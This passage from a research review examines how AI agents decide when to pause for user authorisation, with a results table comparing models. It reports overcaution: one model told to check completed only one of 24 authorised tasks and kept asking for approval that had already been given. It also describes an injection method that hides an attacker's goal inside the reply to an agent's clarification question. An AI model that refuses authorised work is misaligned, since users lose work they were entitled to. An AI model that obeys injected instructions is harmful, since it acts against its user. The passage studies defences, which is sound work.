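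Some of the loss comes from how models are trained, and some is unavoidable. Most of the loss in Zverev and colleagues' models and in Gemma probably came from the training, because other training avoided much of it or because the instructions they ignored were in a trusted place. Some of the over-refusal that Wallace and colleagues found probably came from training too. Loss is unavoidable only when authorised and unauthorised instructions look the same, and its size depends on how much reliable information the model gets about who wrote a text and what the user allowed.

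### Asking the user

An agent could get some of that information by asking the user. This seems especially useful when the user hasn't decided how much authority to give the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a request to "handle my travel" doesn't specify how much the agent may spend or whether it may buy a non-refundable ticket.

In their personnel and server-administration tests, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian also examined whether instructions can teach agents when to pause. Of the scenarios where an agent should pause, 54 have an *authority gap*, meaning the next step is a serious commitment that the user hasn't clearly approved. The agents ran with no special instructions, with instructions to check before acting, or with external software that checked each tool call. As part of that check, a separate model judged whether the user had approved the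 action.

| Model | | No instructions | Told to check | External check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Paused when it should | 53.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| | Completed authorised tasks | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Paused when it should | 68.3% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| | Completed authorised tasks | 70.8% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Paused when it should | 61.7% | 75.8% | 90.0% |
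| | Completed authorised tasks | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |

After being told to check, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks and kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. GPT-5.4-mini improved on both measures, so telling a model to check can work, but it is hard to predict which models it will work for.

The external check did best on both measures for all three models. With it, the share of authorised tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed rose by 50 points. The check can only block actions, so it can't have made the model attempt more of them. But each condition had its own system prompt, which may have made the model more willing to act, perhaps because the model no longer had to decide about permission itself.

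*ASPI* (2026) reports that asking for clarification also makes agents more vulnerable to injections. In its tests, the reply to the agent's question starts with a proper answer and then adds the attacker's goal, written like a casual message from the user. An agent that has just asked for guidance has good reason to expect instructions in the reply.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes a customer-service system that partly remedies this by separating questions about missing details from requests for permission. If the agent asks why a customer wants to cancel an order, the answer supplies a reason but doesn't authorise the cancellation. To get authorisation, software outside the model shows the customer the exact action and its consequences, and the customer's confirmation covers that action once. Any change requires a new confirmation. The extra step makes sense before cancelling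 an order, but if a coding agent asked before running each command in a README, users would soon approve requests without reading them.
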